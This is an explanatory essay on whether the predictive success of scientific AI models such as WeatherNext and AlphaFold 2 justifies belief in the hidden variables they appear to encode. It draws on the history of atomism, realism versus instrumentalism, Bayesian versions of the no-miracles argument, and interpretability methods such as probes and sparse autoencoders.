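# Should we believe in the hidden structure that successful scientific AI models appear to posit?

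## What a scientific AI model could be said to posit

Scientific AI models are computer programs, most of them neural networks, that learn from measurements or simulations to predict things such as the shape of a protein, the path of a hurricane, or the energy of a crystal. Many predict very well. Some researchers who have examined the numbers inside these models report finding physical or biological variables that nobody put there. Does the models' predictive success give us reason to believe that those variables correspond to something real? This question is a new case of scientific realism, an old problem in the philosophy of science.

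The older version of this problem concerns scientific theories. A theory predicts observations by positing things we cannot observe, such as atoms. If the predictions are correct, does that give us reason to believe that atoms exist?

### Atoms around 1900

Some very capable scientists thought it did not. By the end of the nineteenth century, chemists used structural formulas, which show how the atoms in a compound are joined, to predict the properties of substances. In his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, the French physicist Jean Perrin (1926) put the number of such formulas in the hundreds of thousands, but pointed out a weakness in them as evidence for atoms. Chemistry determined only the relative weights of atoms, so the formulas would be the same if every atom were a thousand times smaller.

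The kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a crowd of molecules in motion, gave physicists a second line of support for atomism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century*, the theory explained known gas laws and predicted new ones from about 1860, but its predictions of the heat needed to warm a gas disagreed with measurements. Thermodynamics, which deals with heat and energy and assumes nothing about what matter consists of, was succeeding on problems that atomism had not solved. In the 1870s the American physicist J. Willard Gibbs used it to account for vapour densities that atomists had considered anomalous. Chemists could also use it to predict which way a reaction would run.

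Scientists could do excellent work without positing atoms. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the physicist Pierre Duhem used chemical formulas freely but refused to take them as pictures of atoms arranged in space. The physicist Ernst Mach argued that atoms are superfluous as long as physics can manage without them, though historians now consider his position less clear-cut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Mach* describes one reading in which he came to accept atoms as a hypothesis for organizing appearances.

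Experiments that Perrin began in 1908 changed most minds. Under a microscope, tiny grains in water jiggle without end, which is called Brownian motion. If molecules of the liquid are knocking the grains about, then the grains should behave like very heavy molecules and thin out with height, as the air does. Perrin spent months sorting a kilogram of gamboge, a plant resin, to get a few decigrams of grains of equal size, and counted them at different depths. In one preparation, their number halved with every six thousandths of a millimetre of height, whereas in oxygen the number of molecules halves every five kilometres. The ratio of those two heights and the weight of a grain give the weight of a molecule. That weight in turn gives Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance (32 grams, for oxygen).

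The answer was 68 × 10²². Nothing forced it to be anywhere near earlier estimates. Had the grains all sunk to the bottom, the same calculation would have given infinity, and had they spread evenly it would have given zero. Other measurements on suspended grains gave 62, 60, 64 and 65, in the same units. The blue of the sky gave 65, the electric charge on specks of dust 61, and radioactivity between 62 and 70. (The modern value is 60.2.)

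Ostwald (1912) dropped his opposition to atoms, declaring in the preface to the textbook *Outlines of General Chemistry* that there was now experimental proof of the grained nature of matter. He credited Perrin above all for the part of that proof that came from Brownian motion. But in the same preface he still called the atomic theory "merely a convenient mode of representation" for working out the proportions in which substances combine, and he made little use of it in that part of the book. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, writing long after the scientific dispute had ended, does not think that even Perrin's results commit anyone to believing in atoms. According to Chemistry World's *Questioning the purpose of science*, van Fraassen thinks they show that the atomic hypothesis is "empirically adequate", meaning that it fits what we observe.

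### Two attitudes to a successful theory

Scientific realism is the view that the success of a scientific theory is good reason to believe its claims about things we cannot observe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, realists hold that the world does not depend on our minds, that scientific claims about it should be read literally, as true or false, and that our best theories give us knowledge of it, including the parts we cannot observe. They usually limit this claim to mature theories that have made successful new predictions, and say only that these theories are approximately true. Their best-known argument is that the success of science would be a miracle if such theories were not at least approximately true.

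Instrumentalism is the view that a theory or model is a tool for prediction and that its success gives no reason to believe in the unobservable things it posits. The strictest instrumentalists held that talk of atoms has no literal meaning. Philosophers now often use the word more loosely to include van Fraassen, who grants that claims about atoms are either true or false but sees no need to believe them to use the theory.

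Both definitions depend on a distinction between the observable and the unobservable. Philosophers usually count something as observable only if the unaided human senses can detect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives planets and platypuses as examples of observable things, and proteins and protons as examples of unobservable ones. Scientists tend to count anything an instrument can detect as observable. The difference matters for AI models because laboratories routinely measure much of what they predict, such as the position of an atom in a protein, even though it is invisible to the eye.

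### How a network gets from inputs to outputs

Hurricane forecasting shows how a trained network differs from a theory. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) describes the older "dynamical" models, which use supercomputers to solve equations for the motion and heat of the atmosphere. A physicist can tell from those equations what the model posits. The AI company Google DeepMind instead trained its model, WeatherNext, on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 past storms.

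Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that in tests on cyclones from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones, a gain that had previously taken about a decade. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana. The DeepMind model's forecasts pointed from the start to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026).

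WeatherNext forecasts the strength of cyclones accurately using a grid of squares 28 kilometres on a side, and nobody fully understands how. A cyclone's strength depends on small-scale processes around its core, and meteorologists had thought that forecasting it well required very fine-grained data. Google DeepMind calls the model's accuracy at this resolution an open research question. Something inside the network might represent the state of the core, which the grid is too coarse to show. Or the network might have learned a regularity in the large-scale weather that happens to accompany strong storms. To make sense of either suggestion, we need to know what is inside a network.

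A network makes its predictions by doing arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers, such as temperatures and wind speeds at points on a map, and passes it through a series of layers, each made up of many units. In the simplest design, a unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. For example, a unit with weights 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 4 that receives the inputs 2 and 3 computes 1 − 3 + 4 and passes on 2. The numbers one layer passes on become the inputs to the next, and the last layer's outputs are the prediction. The pattern of numbers at some point in between is called the network's internal representation of that input. This is a technical term, and does not by itself imply that the pattern stands for anything.

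A training program sets the weights. They start out random, and the first predictions are worthless. The program compares each prediction with the right answer, works out how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this process, often millions of times. No one assigns a unit to air pressure or to anything else. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists what people decide in advance for predictive models: the problem, the form of the inputs and outputs, the training data and the measure of success. The list does not include the contents of the middle layers, which result from the adjustments that reduced the error.

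### Built in, predicted or found

A network makes no assertions, so it can be said to posit things only in a loose sense. We can define a posit as something that a model treats as existing or as having a value, but that is not in the data given to the model. This definition covers quite different kinds of things.

Designers build some posits into a model. In materials science, an interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of a set of atoms, and the forces on them, from their positions. Designers commonly have the network compute an energy for each atom and add these up. Training compares the total with a reference value but uses no reference value for any single atom. The model still gives every atom an energy, in physical units, because its designers wrote it that way.

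Other posits are the model's predictions. AlphaFold 2, another Google DeepMind model, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. By King's account, the public database of its predictions covers more than 200 million proteins. No one has measured the great majority of these structures, but a biologist who doubts a prediction can try to crystallize the protein and determine its structure with X-rays. Van Fraassen would still call the atoms unobservable, but this procedure can show that the model is wrong. A storm's predicted landfall is easier to check because people near the beach can see the storm arrive.

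Most of the argument is about variables that nobody built into the model and that it does not output. Researchers train a network for one purpose, study its internal representations afterwards, and report that some pattern in them behaves like a known physical quantity, or like one for which science has no name. Labelling the pattern this way is an interpretation. With an interatomic potential, we know which number in the program is the energy given to an atom, whether or not that energy corresponds to anything in nature. For a variable found after training, researchers must first show that there is such a number.

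### Reading the numbers inside

The simplest tool for finding structure inside a network is a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the network's internal representation. Suppose a network has learned to predict where a ball rolling along a track will be in half a second, and researchers want to know whether it encodes the ball's speed. They run the network on many balls of known speed and record its internal representation of each, say as two numbers. Then they look for the simple formula that best predicts speed from those numbers. Suppose the formula is three times the first number minus half the second. If the numbers for a new ball are 0.9 and 0.4, the probe gives 2.7 − 0.2, or 2.5 metres per second, compared with a true speed of 2.

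Researchers often score a probe by R², which is one minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to the total from always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. If five new balls have true speeds of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the probe gives 2.5, 3.5, 6, 8.5 and 9.5, its squared errors add up to 1. Guessing the average speed, 6, every time would give a total of 40, so R² is 1 − 1/40 = 0.975. The probe can therefore read the speed from the network, though that may be less impressive than it sounds. If the network's input included the ball's last two positions, a tenth of a second apart, then the speed is just their difference multiplied by ten, and a probe on the raw input would have done as well.

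A probe can find only what someone has thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder doesn't need researchers to specify features in advance. It is a second network that takes an internal representation, perhaps a thousand numbers long, and approximates it as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which may hold twenty thousand. Each feature is a fixed pattern of a thousand numbers, scaled up or down before it is added to the sum. Training adjusts the dictionary so that the sum comes close to the original while using few features for any one input, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse". Researchers then look at the inputs on which a given feature is strong. If these are all proteins that bind zinc, for example, they name the feature after zinc binding. The researchers choose both the name and the size of the dictionary, and the size affects which features the autoencoder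 finds.

Neither tool shows whether the network uses the information it contains. To test this, researchers use an intervention, also known as steering, in which they change a feature partway through the network, let the remaining layers run, and observe the effect on the output. In the ball example, adding two-thirds to the first internal number raises the probe's reading by 2 metres per second. If the network uses that reading as a speed, the predicted position half a second ahead should move one metre further along the track. If the prediction stays the same, the later layers do not use the information. Interventions can also mislead, because a large enough change produces a combination of internal numbers that no real ball would produce, which makes any change in the output hard to interpret.

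### Two steps to a real variable

Suppose the tests go well, and the researchers announce that their network has found a real variable, X, meaning a quantity that the system under study has whether or not anyone trains a model on it. They are claiming both that the network contains and uses X and that X exists in the system itself. Probes and interventions test the first claim directly, because they are experiments on a computer program. The second claim, which is about the storm or the protein, needs a further argument, and realists and instrumentalists disagree about that step.

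Either claim can be true without the other. The pressure at the centre of a hurricane is real, and people measured it with barometers long before there were neural networks, but a network might forecast hurricanes well without containing that pressure in any form it uses. Conversely, a network could contain a quantity that exists only in a simulation, perhaps a quirk in how the simulation handles clouds. Dan Brown, operations chief at the US National Hurricane Center, noted in eNCA's report that physics-based models built the baseline on which developers trained the AI ones. Much of the data about past weather is the output of a simulation that meteorologists have adjusted towards the available observations. If a network learned such a quantity from this data, a probe could read it with an R² close to 1, and interventions on it could shift the forecast exactly as expected.

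The difficulty of each step depends on the variable. If X is air pressure, other evidence established long ago that it is real, and the interesting question is what the network does with it. If X is something science has never named, showing that the network uses it still leaves the larger task of showing that it is real.

The dispute over atoms involved only the second step. Physicists had written molecules into the equations of the kinetic theory, so Ostwald knew what the theory posited, though he didn't believe molecules existed. When Perrin measured Avogadro's number, both sides agreed on which quantity in the theory he was measuring. Researchers who find a variable inside a trained network have to establish what, if anything, it represents before they can argue about whether that thing exists.

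## The realist case: accurate prediction is best explained by accurate representation

In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a ...". Philosophers call this the no-miracles argument, and Perrin's results show its appeal. Measurements of resin grains, the blue of the sky and the charge on specks of dust gave roughly the same value for Avogadro's number. We should expect that agreement if molecules exist, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they don't.

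A true theory makes true predictions about what we can observe, but as *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* points out, a false theory could also get everything observable right. Putnam still argued from the success of science to the approximate truth of its theories. Their approximate truth would explain that success, and he thought nothing else would.

The same reasoning can be applied to AI. If a network badly misrepresented the shapes of proteins internally, it would be hard to explain how it predicts so many of them correctly. The philosophers Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel turned this reasoning into an argument in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* (2024). They claim that their argument is as good as the traditional one, so anyone who accepts the traditional argument should accept theirs too, but they do not claim that it is sound. It matters which version of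 the traditional argument they mean, because the simplest version contains a mistake about probability.

### Why one success is not enough

Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, illustrates the mistake with a medical test. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a test for it catches every case but gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Someone picked at random tests positive. If we tested a thousand people, we would expect one true positive and about fifty false alarms, so the chance that this person is ill is only about 2%. Most people would guess that the person is probably ill because they ignore how rare the disease is, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

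The philosopher Colin Howson accused the no-miracles argument of the same fallacy, and Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, rejected a later attempt to rescue it. Treat success as a test for truth. Let T stand for "the theory is approximately true" and S for "the theory makes successful predictions", and write P(S | T) for the probability of S if T holds. The realist says that P(S | T) is high and P(S | not T) is low, and concludes that P(T | S) is high. But Bayes's formula, which tells us how to get from the first two to the third, contains another quantity:

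P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) / [P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | not T) × P(not T)]

The prior, P(T), is the probability that the theory is true before we know whether it succeeds. The posterior, P(T | S), is the probability that it is true given that it succeeds. Suppose true theories succeed 90% of the time and false ones 10% of the time. With a prior of 0.5, the posterior is 0.9. With a prior of 0.01, it is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 0.08. In the second case, success makes the theory about eight times more probable, but there is still about a 92% chance that it is false.

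So an anti-realist who starts with a low enough prior can accept both of the realist's premises and still reject the conclusion. The realist can't just insist on a higher prior, because the dispute is about how probable it is that our theories are true.

### Counting successes across a field

Nyström describes a repair that the philosophers Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed in 2018, and Rowbottom and colleagues build on it. Instead of starting from one successful theory, we look at how often theories in a whole field succeed. (Putnam, after all, wrote about the success of science, not of one theory.) If false theories rarely succeed, and yet plenty of theories in the field do, then some of them must be true. The success rate therefore tells us something about the prior:

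P(S) = P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | not T) × P(not T)

which we can rearrange as

P(T) = [P(S) − P(S | not T)] / [P(S | T) − P(S | not T)]

Rowbottom and colleagues give an example in which 90% of true theories, 10% of false theories and 30% of all theories in a field succeed. The prior probability that a theory is true is then (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. Of 400 theories, 100 are true and 90 of those succeed, while 300 are false and 30 of those succeed. True theories therefore make up 90 of the 120 successes, so the posterior probability that a successful theory is true is 0.75. A successful theory can thus be probably true even in a field where most theories fail.

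The weak point is the assumption that false theories succeed with probability 0.1. If they succeed a quarter of the time instead, and the other rates stay the same, the prior drops to 0.05 / 0.65, or about 0.08, and the posterior to about 0.23. Out of 1,300 theories, 100 are true and 90 of those succeed, but 300 of the 1,200 false ones also succeed, so a successful theory is probably false. The table shows how fast the argument weakens if true theories succeed 90% of the time and the overall success rate is 30%.

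| How often a false theory succeeds | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 18% | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 |

The overall success rate is also hard to establish. Nyström reports that some philosophers think nobody could count or even fairly sample all the theories that scientists have considered. Another critic, Florian Boge, asks why the record of other theories should tell us anything about a new one. If several weather forecasters in ancient Greece had done fairly well, would we trust a stranger who also talked about the weather? Nyström thinks the argument survives these worries, partly because the realist doesn't need an exact count. A rough range may be enough to show that the posterior is above one half.

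For AI, the success rate depends on which systems we count. Rowbottom and colleagues consider predictive AI systems used in science, but scientists mostly keep using the systems that work. If leaving out the failures raised the success rate from 30% to 80%, the formula would give a posterior of 0.98. That would be too high, because inaccurate systems in a group selected for success also succeed more than 10% of the time.

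### From theories to networks

The AI version has the same form, with "the system accurately represents what its task is about" in place of "the theory is approximately true". The premises are that systems that represent their targets accurately usually succeed, and that other systems usually fail. The conclusion is that a successful system probably represents its target accurately. For the argument to work, the numbers partway through a network must stand for something. The technical phrase "internal representation" is only a name for those numbers and doesn't imply that they do.

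One reason to doubt that AI models can represent things accurately is that a theory consists of claims, which can be true or false, whereas a trained network consists of numbers. Rowbottom and colleagues reply that truth is only one kind of accuracy. A map can correctly show that the Nile is 4,100 miles long, even though a map isn't a sentence. Accuracy also comes in degrees. A model of a pendulum that includes friction and a regular push represents a grandfather clock more accurately than a model of a freely swinging weight. Many philosophers already think of scientific theories as collections of models rather than lists of sentences, so they too would have to speak of accuracy instead of truth. This reply seems right, and the realist gives up little by accepting it.

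It is harder to say what makes the numbers stand for one thing rather than another. The philosopher Ronald Giere argued that resemblance can't be enough, because any two things resemble each other in some way, and because a sitter resembles their portrait but doesn't represent it. He concluded that a model represents something only because scientists intend it to, but nobody intended any particular pattern in the middle layers of a network to stand for anything.

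Rowbottom and colleagues answer that representation requires only that one thing be about another, which can happen without intentions. Their example is the brain. According to the leading theories in the philosophy of mind, a brain state can be about a predator because of what causes it, how its structure corresponds to the world, or what function it serves, even though nobody decided what it would stand for. Realists generally believe successful theories in psychology, many of which posit representations in the brain, so it would be odd for them to deny that a network could have representations of the same kind. But the comparison shows only that a network can represent things. To show that a particular network does, researchers need evidence that some pattern inside it corresponds to something in the world and that the network's success depends on that correspondence.

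There is also the problem of finding anything in a network that corresponds to a theory. Rowbottom and colleagues reply that even in ordinary science, a theory never makes a prediction by itself. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier predicted the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Le Verrier needed Newton's law of gravitation, but also estimates of the masses of the known planets, a simplified picture in which planets are points, and several mathematical approximations. He assumed that there was only one unseen planet and that it moved in the same plane as the others. He also used the Titius-Bode law, a rule of thumb about the spacing of planets, to guess that the new planet's orbit was about twice as wide as that of Uranus. (It is actually about one and a half times as wide.)

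When such a prediction succeeds, its success is evidence that everything used to make it is accurate overall. Rowbottom and colleagues conclude that the no-miracles argument was always about this overall accuracy, and that we can apply the argument to a network without finding a theory inside it.

This reply works, but it weakens the case for realism about hidden variables. Le Verrier's apparatus was accurate enough to find a planet, yet one of its parts was false. If success supports only the accuracy of the whole, it isn't evidence that any particular part corresponds to something real. Rowbottom and colleagues accept a version of this point, granting that their argument, if sound, shows that AlphaFold 2 represents proteins accurately but not how it does so.

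*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that the evidence doesn't justify the general belief that a network's units or layers stand for individual aspects of the world, and that at most the network represents its target as a whole. If that is right, a researcher who claims that a network contains a variable X needs evidence about X itself, because the network's accurate predictions don't provide it.

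### Whether simplicity picks out the true parts

To decide which parts of a theory to believe, realists traditionally favour simplicity, which they think is a sign of truth. Anti-realists think simple theories are just easier to use. In the abstract of the talk *Machine Learning, Interpretability and the Scientific Realism Debate*, Votsis considers what machine learning can add to this dispute.

Votsis discusses two techniques, pruning and integrated gradients. In pruning, researchers delete many of a network's weights and retrain the rest. The pruned network can be less than 10–20% of the original size and just as accurate, or sometimes more accurate. Integrated gradients measures how much each input feature contributed to an output.

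According to Votsis, pruning, which removes parts of a neural network, provides some evidence for both realists and anti-realists. The original network was highly accurate even though most of it was dispensable, which suggests that success is a poor guide to truth. People also prune networks partly for convenience, to make training faster. But if a network can shrink so much without losing accuracy, the part that remains may have contained some truth all along. And if pruning makes the network more accurate, it may have removed something false, much as a physicist corrects a false assumption by adding air resistance to a model that had left it out.

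Votsis's abstract doesn't settle which of these readings is right, and pruning alone probably can't either. Pruning does help with the problem raised by Le Verrier's false rule of thumb, because it can show that a network's success didn't depend on most of its weights. But the weights that remain may not represent the world accurately. If a network had learned a quirk of the simulation that produced its training data, pruning it would give a smaller network with the same quirk.

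### What training explains

There seems to be a much more ordinary explanation of why networks predict well, which is that a training program kept adjusting their weights until they did. It's unclear why we would need to bring in accurate representation as well.

Rowbottom and colleagues reply that training explains how a network came to be the way it is, whereas the no-miracles argument concerns why the network, as it now is, works. Suppose AlphaFold 2 had appeared fully formed on Google DeepMind's servers, with no training history. It would predict protein structures just as well, and something about its present state would have to explain that. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Jarrett Leplin. Strict entry requirements explain why the finalists at Wimbledon are great tennis players, but to explain why a particular finalist is so good, we have to talk about things like technique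 and athleticism.

We can test this reply on the simplest system selected for accuracy, a table that lists the right answer to every training example. If the table popped into existence, it would still answer those examples perfectly, because the answers are written in it. So the reply is correct that a fact about the system's present state explains its accuracy, but that fact doesn't have to involve any hidden structure. The table is useless for new examples, so the realist's case depends on success with new examples and on how different they are from the training examples.

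Philosophers of science distinguish between predicting a result and accommodating it, which means building a theory to fit it. Many think that accommodation supports a theory less than prediction does. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, argue that the new examples a network is tested on are usually not very different from the ones it was trained on. They point out that training selects a network for the patterns that run through its data, not for individual examples. If a new example has all the same patterns, then the network was in effect selected to get it right, even though the example was not in the training data.

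A network was trained on small images of tissue from one Dutch hospital to recognize breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Its score was the chance that it would rate a random cancerous image as more likely to be cancerous than a random healthy one. It scored 0.98 on new images from the same hospital and 0.94 on images from another hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently.

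Pizzochero and Ratti then measured how unfamiliar each image from the second hospital was to the network by comparing the network's internal representation of it with those of the ten most similar training images. The scale ran from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). The median was 0.11 for images the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. So the network tended to do better on familiar images, and it was also less confident about unfamiliar ones.

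Pizzochero and Ratti found something similar in ESM-2, a much larger network that Meta trained on protein sequences. They took 300 proteins that entered a database in 2026, about five years after ESM-2's training data ends, hid 15% of the amino acids in each, and had the network fill the gaps. Where it was right, the new proteins' median distance from the ten most similar proteins in a sample of 10,000 older ones was 0.17. They conclude that most of the success of such models is accommodation. That kind of success is no miracle, because the way we select models explains it.

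These measurements are hard to interpret because they depend on the network's own internal representation. If the cancer network had learned what cancer looks like, whatever the stain, it would represent tumours from the two hospitals similarly, and the distance between them would be small. But we should also expect a small distance if the network was only repeating familiar patterns.

Selection also doesn't fully explain the 0.94. It explains why the network fits patterns in the first hospital's images, but not why some of those patterns also distinguish cancerous from healthy tissue at a hospital that contributed nothing to its training. That has to do with the tissue. Pizzochero and Ratti agree that success at the second hospital should make us more confident that the network relies on features the two hospitals share, but they don't think this is the kind of success that would be a miracle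 if realism were false.

Even if training history isn't a rival explanation of a network's success, it does weaken the realist's case in another way. A network filled with random numbers would have almost no chance of predicting anything unless it happened to represent its target accurately. But if a program has adjusted the network millions of times to bring its outputs closer to the right answers, it has a much better chance of succeeding without accurate representation. In the formula, training raises the probability that an inaccurate system succeeds, and raising that from 0.1 to 0.25 was enough to reverse the argument's conclusion.

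There are reasons to think that a model has a fairly high probability of predicting accurately even if it doesn't represent its target accurately. Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, argues that training usually first finds a patchwork of disconnected components that each work for some inputs. Once the predictions are good enough, there is little pressure to replace the patchwork with a single structure. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, compares the ML models scientists use to toy models, which can teach us something even though they are so simplified that they hardly resemble their targets.

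Weather forecasting provides some evidence that a model can predict very well without capturing everything that matters. AI models have beaten the leading physics-based systems on many standard tests. But in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that a physics-based model was consistently better than several AI models, including GraphCast, at forecasting weather more extreme than any on record. A realist could answer that those AI models represent ordinary weather accurately and only go wrong outside it. That may be true, but it limits the realist's conclusion to ordinary weather.

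### Claiming less

Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel have since replaced their argument with a weaker one. In the abstract of a talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, one of its authors admits to two doubts about whether the earlier argument was as plausible as the traditional one, and introduces quasi-representations to address them. *Explaining AI's successes* (Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel 2026) defines these as things that would count as representations if they were about something.

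The network that predicts where a rolling ball will be in half a second might have an internal number that rises and falls with the ball's speed, and its later layers might use that number to work out how far the ball will go. The 2024 argument requires the number to be about the speed, not just to behave as if it were. According to the 2026 argument, the network's success gives us reason to think that it contains something that does this job, whether or not that thing is about the speed. The argument therefore no longer depends on winning the dispute with Giere over intentions.

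They say that the new argument is more plausible because it claims less, and that it has as much force as no-miracles reasoning has in the traditional case. They also count it as an advantage that both anti-realists and selective realists, who believe only some parts of a successful theory, can accept the conclusion. This is less of an advantage for someone deciding whether to believe in a hidden variable, because if an anti-realist can accept that a network contains quasi-representations, their existence doesn't settle whether anything in the world corresponds to them.

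Giving up aboutness may also limit what we can learn from a network. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) reports that the dominant view in the philosophy of modelling is that we can learn about the world from a model only if the model represents it. On that view, even if a quasi-representation explains why a network predicts well, it might not entitle us to draw any conclusions about the ball.

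A claim this weak might also be trivial. If anything that leads to the right outputs counts as a quasi-representation, then saying that successful networks contain quasi-representations only means that they succeed. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel defend their argument against this charge. Their standard of success helps them. In a passage quoted by Pizzochero and Ratti, they assume that a network is not empirically successful if it only gets its training examples right, which rules out the table of answers.

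Pizzochero and Ratti also give the idea more content by suggesting that a quasi-representation is close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called a "real pattern". We could describe a picture made of 900 black or white dots by listing the colour of every dot. But if the picture shows five evenly spaced black bars, we can describe it much more briefly, and by Dennett's standard that makes the pattern real. A table of answers doesn't shorten anything, so a network that contains patterns of this kind has done something the table hasn't, which makes the claim non-trivial. But one hospital's way of staining slides is also a pattern that makes its images easier to describe, and a network could use it without having learned anything about cancer.

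Both versions have consequences for explainable AI, which tries to make the workings of AI systems intelligible to people. Rowbottom and colleagues concluded in 2024 that, in science, a method of explanation should uncover the representations a system uses, and that not every method can do this. By that standard, a probe must be paired with an intervention. The same standard makes sense for quasi-representations, since they are supposed to explain the network's success, and something the network doesn't use can't explain it. A method that meets the standard would identify what the network uses, which is the first of the two steps towards a real variable.

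### Running the argument backwards

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel argue that if the traditional no-miracles argument is sound, so is the one for AI. A realist who accepts the traditional argument should therefore conclude that successful AI systems probably represent their targets accurately. But Rowbottom and colleagues also point out that an anti-realist can accept the same conditional and reason the other way. If networks often succeed without accurately representing their targets, then the argument for AI is unsound, and so is the traditional one.

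To avoid that conclusion, a realist could reject the conditional by finding a relevant difference between theories and networks. Pizzochero and Ratti offer one. Einstein arrived at general relativity partly from principles, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, that did not come from data about starlight. When the theory correctly predicted how the Sun bends starlight, that success was partly due to those principles. The constraints on a typical network are generic, so nearly everything it gets right about a new example comes from patterns in its training data. On this view, the success of general relativity could be good evidence for the theory even if the success of most networks shows very little. AlphaFold 2 falls in between, because its designers built in knowledge about proteins and geometric rules that any protein structure must satisfy.

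## The instrumentalist case: use the predictions and believe no more

A biologist can use AlphaFold 2 every day without having any view about what goes on inside it. Instrumentalists think nobody needs one, and they have two arguments. The first is that we get the full benefit of a model's predictions whether or not we believe in what it posits. The second is that a trained network doesn't posit anything, so there is nothing in it to believe or doubt.

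A finding can weaken one instrumentalist argument without affecting another. Suppose researchers showed that a network contains a number that tracks the electric charge on each atom, and that it uses this number to predict how molecules react. This would count against the view that networks posit nothing, but van Fraassen could accept the result and still see no need to believe in charges on atoms.

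### Accepting a theory without believing it

Van Fraassen set out constructive empiricism in *The Scientific Image* (1980). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008), he holds that science aims at empirically adequate theories. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true, including those that nobody ever observes. Accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it. A chemist who accepts atomic theory in this sense uses it to design experiments, explains the results in terms of atoms, and bets that the theory will account for new phenomena, but need not believe that atoms exist.

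The main argument for believing only the predictions is about risk. Any true theory is also empirically adequate, so a theory can't be more likely to be true than to be empirically adequate. Believing that it is true therefore adds a risk of error, and no observation could show that the risk was worth taking, because whatever we observed would fit the theory's empirical adequacy just as well. Realists can reply that belief in empirical adequacy already goes far beyond the evidence, so we may as well believe the theory is true. Van Fraassen answers that "one might as well hang for a sheep as for a lamb" is not a principle of epistemology.

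This is a claim about what science aims at, and it doesn't forbid anyone to believe in atoms. Van Fraassen thinks that believing in them can be perfectly rational, but that science doesn't require it. Mohler and Monton, in *Notes to Constructive Empiricism*, add that he allows science to have other aims but denies that truth about the unobservable is one of them.

In the early twentieth century, the American physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron. Van Fraassen's account of this measurement suggests how he might view training a network. A realist would say that Millikan discovered a fact about electrons. Van Fraassen says that atomic theory had left a quantity open, and the experiment filled in the value the theory needed to fit what we observe. Training seems to fit this description even better, since designers leave millions of weights open and a program fills in whatever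 values make the outputs fit the data. If Millikan's result doesn't require us to believe in electrons, it's hard to see how a network's weights could require us to believe in anything.

But constructive empiricism rules out more belief than most users of AI models would. For van Fraassen, even someone looking through a microscope sees an image, not a cell, so the atomic positions that AlphaFold 2 outputs are as unobservable as anything in its middle layers. A constructive empiricist would expect X-ray experiments to produce the patterns that a predicted structure implies, without believing that the atoms are really arranged that way. Most biologists who call AlphaFold 2 a tool believe in the structures and are sceptical only about hidden variables. That position is reasonable, but since they already believe in atoms, they need an argument other than van Fraassen's for accepting the network's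 output and not its hidden variables.

### Successful theories that turned out to be false

The history of science may provide such a reason. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) lists a dozen once-successful theories whose central terms, as far as we can now tell, refer to nothing. These theories posited such things as the crystalline spheres of ancient and medieval astronomy, the humours of early medicine, phlogiston (which chemists thought burning things gave off), and caloric (a fluid that physicists identified with heat).

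The ether is probably the most impressive case. Nineteenth-century physicists thought this medium filled space and carried light. Augustin Fresnel's version of the theory predicted a bright spot at the centre of a circular disc's shadow, which sounds absurd but turned out to be correct. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell said the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Atomism, which we now think was right about what exists, had done so badly in the eighteenth century that most chemists gave it up.

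Such cases led to an argument that philosophers call the pessimistic induction. Many successful theories posited things that don't exist, so our own successful theories probably do too. Laudan guessed that for every highly successful past theory that referred to real things, there were six that didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* questions the basis for this ratio because nobody has agreed on how to count theories or what makes one successful. It also objects that judging current theories as a group ignores the evidence for them, which is far better than the evidence for the humours was.

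As the philosopher Peter Lewis pointed out, the induction also has the same base-rate problem as the simple no-miracles argument. Suppose that every true theory succeeds, that only 5% of false ones do, and that one theory in fifty is true. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 true ones and 49 false ones succeed. Most successful theories are then false, even though success is strong evidence of truth, raising its probability from 2% to 29%. So a long list of successful false theories doesn't show that success is poor evidence, because true theories may just have been rare in the past.

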